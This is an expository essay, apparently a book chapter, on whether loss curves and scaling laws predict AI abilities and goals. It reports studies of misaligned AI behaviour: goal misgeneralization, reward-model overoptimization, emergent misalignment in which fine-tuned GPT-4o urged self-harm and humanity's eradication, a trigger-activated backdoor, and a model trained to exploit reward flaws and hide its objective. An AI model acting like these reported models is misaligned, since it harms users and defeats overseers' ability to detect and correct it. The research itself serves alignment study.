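No one has yet used any of these methods to identify a goal in a trained network. The closest results concern which of two algorithms a network uses to balance parentheses, and the removal of a preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues regard the second as a test case for alignment because developers who cannot control such a simple preference have little reason to expect to control important ones. This argument is reasonable, and the partial success counts in the program's favor.

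Hidden goals are harder to study this way than answer length, because researchers can calculate a susceptibility only for a property φ that they have chosen and can measure. Wang and colleagues could use RM-Bench because others had already written thousands of comparisons in which a preference for length leads to the wrong choice. For a network that behaves well whenever anyone is testing it, nobody knows what φ should be. Hoogland suggests that the geometry might reveal the structure behind such behavior without a test designed for it, as the second pattern in the table of attention heads revealed the induction circuit. In that case, though, researchers already knew what an induction circuit was and could recognize it.

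## Why a predicted loss does not fix abilities or goals

A developer can tell from a loss of 1.9 how well a model predicts text, but not directly whether it can write a working program or what it would do with access to someone's bank account. Some researchers have tried to forecast abilities from smaller models, with mixed success, and goals are harder to forecast.

### Forecasting GPT-4's coding ability

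OpenAI forecast one of GPT-4's abilities as well as its loss. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and measured each model's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a problem that work. To models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it fitted the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is the compute and α and k are positive constants. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left side. A model with a typical pass rate of 10 percent would then have a larger successor with a pass rate of √0.1, or about 32 percent.

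OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Registering a forecast of an ability in advance is an achievement, and few developers have published anything like it. But the formula applies only to problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can predict only how much better a model will get at something smaller models can occasionally do.

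OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict. The model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was the right decision. Suppose someone had a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $50, took the bet, and won. The expected result was a loss of $85, so the answer is no. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model first sees several solved examples in which the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The answers in these examples are correct, but they fit two rules, one based on the expected result and one based on the actual outcome.

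Among smaller models, performance on this task fell as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. However, OpenAI doesn't mention registering a forecast for this task, so this isn't a failed prediction like the one for easy coding problems.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one example, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

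People can misjudge the cause of a flat stretch in such a curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had proposed.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the loss on each token starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the probability of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

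| Compute | Loss per token | Average tokens right out of ten | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 0.005 percent |
| 10 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 0.7 percent |
| 100 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 8 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 8.8 | 29 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 9.4 | 54 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 9.7 | 73 percent |

The loss follows an exact power law and the number of correct tokens rises steadily. But a test that credits only perfect answers makes the model look incapable at 10 units of compute and fairly competent at 10,000.

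When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT models' arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, the jump became a steady improvement. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, nobody had reported emergent abilities in large vision models, but Schaeffer's team produced an apparent jump in one by scoring it as strictly as researchers score language models.

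Other researchers think token edit distance is a poor measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance was only weakly related to how often the model got the whole word right. So even someone who forecast this smoother measure perfectly could not have predicted from it when the model would become useful.

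Wei and colleagues had already suggested that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as model size increased, even among small models whose scores were flat. However, they couldn't predict from the loss when the scores would rise sharply. They had also seen jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

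*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. It will choose that answer if the three wrong ones have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but not if one of them has 0.5. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

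The jump in usefulness can be real even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly, because a sum with most of its digits right is little help to someone who needs the correct answer. But forecasting depends heavily on whether small models show any sign of a later ability, and that sign can be very faint. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports pass rates on one hard HumanEval problem. Models with 30, 100 and 200 million parameters never solved it. At 500 million the pass rate was 0.000625, or one success in 1,600 attempts, and at 1.5 billion it was still only 0.008. If each model had made a single attempt, all of them would almost certainly have failed.

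Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to the broader claim that scale brings unexpected new abilities. They consider it unfalsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

### How often loss predicts performance

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from a study in which other researchers had tried to predict models' scores from their loss. Scores followed a simple, predictable trend on 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

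The trend also depended on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different datasets, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. When that text came from the web, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner at answering questions about a conversation than models trained on C4, but the order reversed when the text was computer code. On a test of common sense, one team's models got better and then worse, while another team's followed a clean scaling law. The teams used different architectures and numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

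Lourie and colleagues cautioned that they had shown such predictions to be unreliable only as researchers currently make them. Later work gives some support to this caution, at least for predictions of the loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) investigated reports that scaling laws break down in small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

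For abilities, the 2026 paper relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. This would be useful for comparing existing models. But a developer planning a model with a lower loss than any before it has no model with the same loss to compare it with, and the paper acknowledges that its abilities may be hard to predict.

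A model's loss probably corresponds only approximately to its performance on particular tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently on other tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss of models trained on chemical data fell as the models, datasets and compute grew, while their performance on particular tasks varied widely. The paper suggests periodically testing models on a small sample of the task itself.

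Abilities are easier to predict when developers tightly control the setup. Accuracy then often follows a simple power law in compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Post-training can still change accuracy substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. Developers can therefore forecast many abilities, but they have to establish the trend separately for each task and keep checking that it holds.

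### Three meanings of "goal"

GPT-4 also shows that a model's behavior can change while its average exam performance stays the same. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not change the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, but credits it with making the model more factual and better at behaving as intended. Correctly predicting every exam score would not have been enough to predict this change.

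To ask what goals training produces, one first has to separate three things that people mean by the word:

- A goal can be a disposition, something a system regularly does in the situations where people have observed it. Moths have a disposition to circle lamps.
- It can be a represented objective, meaning that something inside the system stands for a desired result and the system uses it to choose what to do. Deep Blue had a formula for judging chess positions.
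- It can be a tendency to steer outcomes. A system with such a tendency brings about a similar result in unfamiliar situations, and finds another way when its usual methods fail.

A system can have one of these without the others. A language model writing a story may represent the villain's aims in detail without adopting them. The alignment dispute is mainly about steering, because a system that keeps finding new routes to a bad result is much more dangerous than one with a bad habit. Soares is referring to steering when he writes that powerful AIs will care about outcomes, and he makes no claim about how they will do so internally.

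The case that a loss curve leaves goals open then runs:

1. Loss and reward measure performance in training situations.
2. Networks with different goals can perform equally well in those situations.
3. The same networks may behave differently elsewhere.
4. So the loss or reward does not tell us which goal a network learned.

Almost by definition, loss and reward measure performance in training situations. Loss on held-out data measures mostly the same thing, because developers usually draw that data from the same source as the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether networks can perform alike in training and differently elsewhere. The two best-known experiments are old, and both used systems far simpler than current chatbots.

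### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a final classifier and the order in which they saw the training examples.

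On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model that predicts an implication whenever all the words of one sentence appear in the other will get this wrong. The copies' accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent.

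So the copies had near-equal scores but had learned very different rules, and only by chance. On five of the shortcut test's six main categories, however, the copies performed much alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. This fits the hope that geometry can distinguish solutions with similar training scores.

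McCoy and colleagues compared the BERT copies by accuracy instead of loss, and copies with the same accuracy could have had somewhat different losses. The experiment is good evidence that training does not always determine which rules a network learns, but BERT was only labeling sentences, not steering toward a goal.

### The agent that ran to the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that pursue goals, though only in simple games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

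They describe this as a difference between the intended objective, which the developers reward, and the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to pursue. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and averages over the possibilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward R. The other explanation assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule without optimizing anything, and averages over possible rules. If the first formula gives the observed path a higher probability than this average does, but the agent earns little reward, then the agent is still competent but is pursuing the wrong goal. This definition relies only on behavior, so it doesn't require finding an objective represented inside the agent.

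Success rates can be misleading here. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Unlike the copies of BERT, these agents made the same mistake whatever random seed they were trained with. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end fitted the training rewards equally well, but training reliably favored the right-hand end. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves and had learned to go right, and a critic, which estimated future reward and had learned to value a particular location. An investigator who looked inside the agent for a represented objective might have found the critic's and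 mispredicted what the agent would do.

The same team produced other mistaken goals in mazes. One agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing. A third learned to head for the top right corner, where it had always found cheese. It still headed there after training in which the cheese's position varied within a small area near the corner, so a goal can persist even when it no longer fits the reward perfectly.

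More varied training data largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original result, found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, while developers of a general-purpose system would have to think of the alternative goals themselves.

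Hindsight Neglect shows the same ambiguity in language models, although there it comes from the examples in a prompt instead of training data. The examples fitted both a rule about odds and a rule about results. Among the smaller models, larger ones followed the unintended rule about results more often, but GPT-4 did not follow it. Scale can therefore change how a model resolves such an ambiguity, for worse or for better. Hindsight Neglect only tests which rule a model uses to answer a question, however. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a language model's behavior much more widely, come closer to testing its goals.

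### Possibility is not probability

These experiments show that training can leave a model's goal undetermined, but not how often it produces a bad one. Many arguments for pessimism fill this gap by counting possible goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so training will probably produce one of the others.

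Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to a report by Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while planning to gain power. The counting argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, so there seem to be far more possible schemers than honest systems. Belrose and Pope point out that similar counting would predict that neural networks never generalize, because most functions that fit a set of training data are wrong about everything else.

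The modular addition network described earlier is a good example. Its training left out about 8,900 pairs, each with 113 possible answers. The number of ways to fill in those answers has more than 18,000 digits, and only one way is completely correct. Choosing among them at random would almost certainly give wrong answers for most pairs, but the network got nearly all of them right.

Counting the goals that fit the training data doesn't show which one a network will learn unless we also know how strong training's inductive bias is. This bias is a tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a million unintended goals fit the data as well as the intended one. If the bias favors the intended goal over each rival by ten million to one, the network will learn the intended goal about 91 percent of the time. If the bias is a thousand to one, the chance falls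 to about 0.1 percent.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that networks generalize because researchers spent decades developing methods that help them do so. The addition network supports this reply, since it needed weight decay to do more than memorize its training pairs. Researchers could also check their progress by testing the network on held-out pairs, but they have no equivalent test for a situation that has never arisen, such as an AI having a real opportunity to seize power.

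The bias does not always favor what developers want. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback, and in CoinRun the bias consistently favored the wrong goal. Belrose and Pope have a good case against treating a count as a probability. But the argument that loss does not determine a network's goals does not depend on counting, so their criticism does not refute it.

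### Shared representations

Simon and colleagues cite the shared inductive biases and similar internal representations of different networks as evidence of an emerging science. If networks converge on similar representations, they may also converge on similar goals, which would leave less uncertainty about their goals than the logical argument implies. Convergence would also help alignment because what researchers learned about one system's goals would be more likely to apply to the next.

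The copies of BERT count against this hope. They began with identical pretrained weights but still ended up with different rules for using the same knowledge. Pessimists similarly distinguish an AI that can describe human values accurately from one that pursues them. Critics reply that a language model can be trained to follow abstract written principles, so its understanding does influence its conduct. They also ask how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. With current methods, neither side can show what a model would do in untested circumstances.

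### Testing the pessimists' claim

Soares expects AIs to end up caring about "correlates of the training signal" in strange and very particular ways. He again compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them tastes, such as a taste for ice cream, that are only loosely related to having descendants. Barnett and colleagues complain that Soares and Yudkowsky offer no "testable theory that can be falsified with data". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to emergence also applies here, because Soares doesn't specify which correlates an AI will care about.

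Many critics also reject the comparison between evolution and training. They argue that evolution shaped how the brain learns, while a person learns to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. In their view, learning within a lifetime is more like training a network, and here it produced a liking for the thing that gave the reward. Soares's defenders answer that he needs the example only to show that selecting for a result does not guarantee a mind that wants that result. CoinRun shows this without relying on biology.

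That modest claim can be tested, and it has passed some tests. Soares also believes a much stronger claim, that by default a powerful AI will care about outcomes that include nothing good. An agent that runs past a coin is very weak evidence for this, because a few randomly placed coins during training corrected its goal, and even its original goal was closely related to what its developers wanted.

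Soares thinks the decisive test may come too late to be useful. He imagines making a man named Bob the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether Bob would abuse real power over a country. Bob's good behavior would prove little, because the townspeople could still stop him. This is a reasonable worry about relying on tests of behavior, but it doesn't show what Bob wants or give any reason to be confident that he is bad.

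A more useful theory would predict, before training, which of several goals a network will learn from a given dataset. The idea that networks tend to learn simple goals with frequent feedback is a start, but it is too vague to predict the result even in small cases. For example, we can't use it to predict that an agent trained to reach a yellow line will follow the color and ignore the shape.

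## Measurements that do bear on goals and character

Some measurements of deep learning systems bear on what those systems will pursue. The skeptics' reply, that the regularities of deep learning concern loss and local computations rather than goals, is wrong if it means that no such measurements exist. Researchers have fitted a curve to the gap between what training rewards and what developers want, and have found features inside language models that make them more or less malicious. They can also predict, with moderate success, how training a model to have one trait will change its others. Most of these results concern dispositions, and only a few come close to measuring goals in the sense of steering outcomes.

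### How far a proxy can be trusted

A reward model learns from people's judgments, so the score it gives a chatbot's answer is only a proxy for the true reward, which is how good people would find that answer. Under Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly this happens.

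Human judgments are expensive, so the team at OpenAI replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The team then used a small model's scores to choose answers and checked those answers against the large model's scores.

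One way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. With a thousand, it selected a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90, and the true score fell to −0.34.

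Single questions are erratic. With 30,000 answers to this one, the true score went up again. But averages over many questions followed a smooth curve:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the true reward, measured from the chatbot's starting level, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the chatbot would ordinarily give. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

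KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The true reward peaks there, at α²/(4β), and falls afterwards. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, and the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
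| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a developer who watched only the proxy score would keep sampling past 147 answers because that score keeps rising, and would use more computation to get worse answers.

Gao and his coauthors chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This was an advance prediction, like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, although it covered a much smaller range.

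Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It also moved the chatbot much further in KL divergence for the same gain in true reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β, so the team could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. A larger chatbot peaked at almost the same place, but the team tried only two chatbot sizes.

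Gao and colleagues could partly explain the curve's shape. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent random noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. This explains why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it declines. The team attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The preference for long answers described earlier is an example, since a proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long.

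*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the reinforcement-learning curve on methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments standing in for true reward, the curve fit the results with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization.

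These curves describe the gap that alignment researchers worry about, so they are a fair counterexample to the claim that the regularities apply only to loss. But they measure only the size of the gap. They don't show what the system is pursuing, and a system that answers a riddle about a sponge by describing a tornado may not be pursuing anything. The experiment also used another model's score as the true reward, so it leaves out people's mistakes about which answers they want. Gao and his coauthors advised caution in extrapolating the curves, because their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They thought that later systems might do so, and that the curves could then stop holding.

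### A model trained on insecure code

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. When the training answers were insecure only for prompts that contained a trigger, the model was malicious only when it saw the trigger.

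The finding, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Before releasing it, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of a long list of possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real result as highly surprising. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several cases in which the field misjudged what a model would learn from its training.

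Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found that the effect did not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and every dataset made it broadly malicious. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

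The OpenAI team also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In fine-tuning, the model imitates whole answers that another model was told to get wrong, so it might learn a bad attitude from the text. In reinforcement learning, the grader provides only a number, with no text to imitate. Wang and colleagues inferred that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

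### The persona behind it

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features and was trained on GPT-4o's activations. They compared each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept 1,000 candidates from among the features whose activity had risen most. They then added each candidate's direction to the original model to see whether this caused misaligned behavior, and identified the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

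The most powerful feature, which the team called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious in the style of a comic-book villain, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehavior. The change in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

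This suggests an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Villains are more likely to give wrong answers, so fine-tuning can easily reduce the loss on those answers by strengthening a villainous character. This also strengthens the character's opinions about money, power and human beings. Later work on open models supports parts of this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

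Researchers understand this mechanism much less precisely than the induction heads and modular addition described earlier, because nobody has traced how the persona feature affects later computations. But the feature concerns character, and researchers can change the model's character by changing it.

Other researchers doubt that a persona explains the misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a prompt telling a model to be evil affected its answers in a different pattern from fine-tuning on bad data. They also rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content. This cut misalignment by about half on average, though the format should not matter that much if the model has adopted an evil persona.

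Li and colleagues also tested a claim that different datasets make models misaligned along the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical. Those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made the medical model behave worse.

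Domingues and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a single "evilness" score can hide the differences a developer most needs to know about. Researchers still don't know why narrow training has such broad effects.

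It is also unclear how malicious training data must be to cause misalignment. In *Position* (2026), which argues that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual art preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 cases. That rate, 5.9 percent, is about as high as the 4 percent another team had reported for insecure code. But when Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, they saw almost no misalignment. Unusual data may therefore be enough to disturb a model's character, even when it is harmless.

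### How sharply it sets in

Sudden changes would matter for a science of training because they might be phase transitions of the kind singular learning theory describes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) treats them as established. It cites experiments in which researchers trained only a tiny add-on to a model, and the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. In related work by Arnold and Lörch, the size of the gradient peaked well before the model's behavior changed, so the peak could serve as a warning.

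Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce this pattern consistently. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The small add-on turned abruptly at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though the model's behavior changed in those too. They also point out that the usual score counts an answer as misaligned if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100, and such a cutoff can make gradual change look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for abilities.

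The proportion of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues varied the mix of correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers, or 75 percent of the code answers, were bad. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active with as little as 5 percent bad data, when tests of the model's behavior still showed no misalignment. This is a useful early warning if someone already knows which feature to watch.

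Another result bears on the argument that a model's loss does not determine its goals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' loss on narrow sets of bad training data with their behavior on unrelated questions. In most cases, lower loss went with worse behavior, along a roughly logarithmic curve. They then trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a version that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found none that was much better.

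In this case, loss did predict character. But the prediction works only after researchers have established what a particular dataset does to a particular model, and Zhang and colleagues varied only the schedule. The 100 copies of BERT also shared a recipe, yet some learned different rules. These results suggest that models with the same loss can differ in character more in some cases than in others, and that researchers can measure how much.

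### Predicting a change of character

It would be more useful to know how a dataset will change a model before training on it. The best-known attempt uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a description of a trait in ordinary language is enough to produce one automatically. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases:

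v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Researchers can steer a model with v, as they do with a feature, and measure how far the model has moved along v. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes this measurement at every checkpoint of a training run, for several traits at once.

To forecast the effect of training, researchers first run the model on the proposed training answers and on the answers it would have given, and calculate how much further the training answers lie along v. If they lie much further toward "evil", training on them should make the model more evil. Consistent with this, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that data written in the voice of an evil character produced a larger shift along v than merely incorrect advice did, and that models trained on it later showed more of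 the trait.

Li and colleagues instead predicted which questions would draw the most malicious answers from a model after harmful fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the center of the training data in the model's activations. Afterward, questions closer to the center got more malicious answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning.

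This is a surprisingly strong correlation for a quantity that anyone can calculate in advance, but it somewhat overstates how well the quantity predicts. The scores are averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out exceptions, and the correlation comes from the layer of each network where it was strongest, though many other layers also worked. Zhang and colleagues, who used another method to predict scores for individual questions, accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation. All these forecasts also start from data that people already know to be bad.

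Hunter and colleagues ran a broader test. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and care for the user, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each. They then measured how all the other traits changed, and compared several ways of predicting those changes:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
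| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average change from training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best attempt | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to convey no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

Running the same experiment on a different model gave the best prediction. The regularity resembles a scaling law in that researchers can extend a measured pattern to a new case without being able to derive it. It also carries over between models, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a large model's character from a smaller one. But much of the change had little to do with the trait in question. One model drifted back toward how it was before its developers trained it to be an assistant, almost regardless of what the new data contained.

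Some side effects would be hard to guess. Training models to be cooperative made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience made them more inclined toward self-preservation. The training method also mattered, since changes from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those from fine-tuning on examples of the same trait. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models much smaller than the leading ones, and used a language model to score the answers. They conclude that such changes have a structure but remain hard to predict.

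This work consists of falsifiable predictions about character, made in advance, which is much of what skeptics asked for. The predictions are still not accurate enough, because a correlation of 0.71 would not reassure someone about to train a system with access to a power grid.

### A planted objective

In these experiments, researchers knew which traits they were looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, came closer to the situation that worries people. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also learned to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. The researchers then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

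The model exploited a flaw it had only read about, which is more than a habit. It behaved as if it were trying to please reward models, and it found new ways to do so. By the definitions given earlier, this is closer to steering than anything in the studies of insecure code.

Four teams who had been told nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to make the model misbehave, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

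Access clearly helped, but with only four teams it is hard to say which kind of access helped most. The training data contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting, so a team that searched the data well could find the answer there. There would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. The experiment does show that investigators can identify an objective without being told what it is, at least when other people have put it in the model and it affects the model's behavior.

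Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own search was easier still, because they already knew what the misbehavior was, could readily produce it, and were comparing a model before and after a brief period of training. Their method also gave a hint of a problem it was not designed for. When they trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but the toxic persona feature became more active. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

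### What developers do before a release

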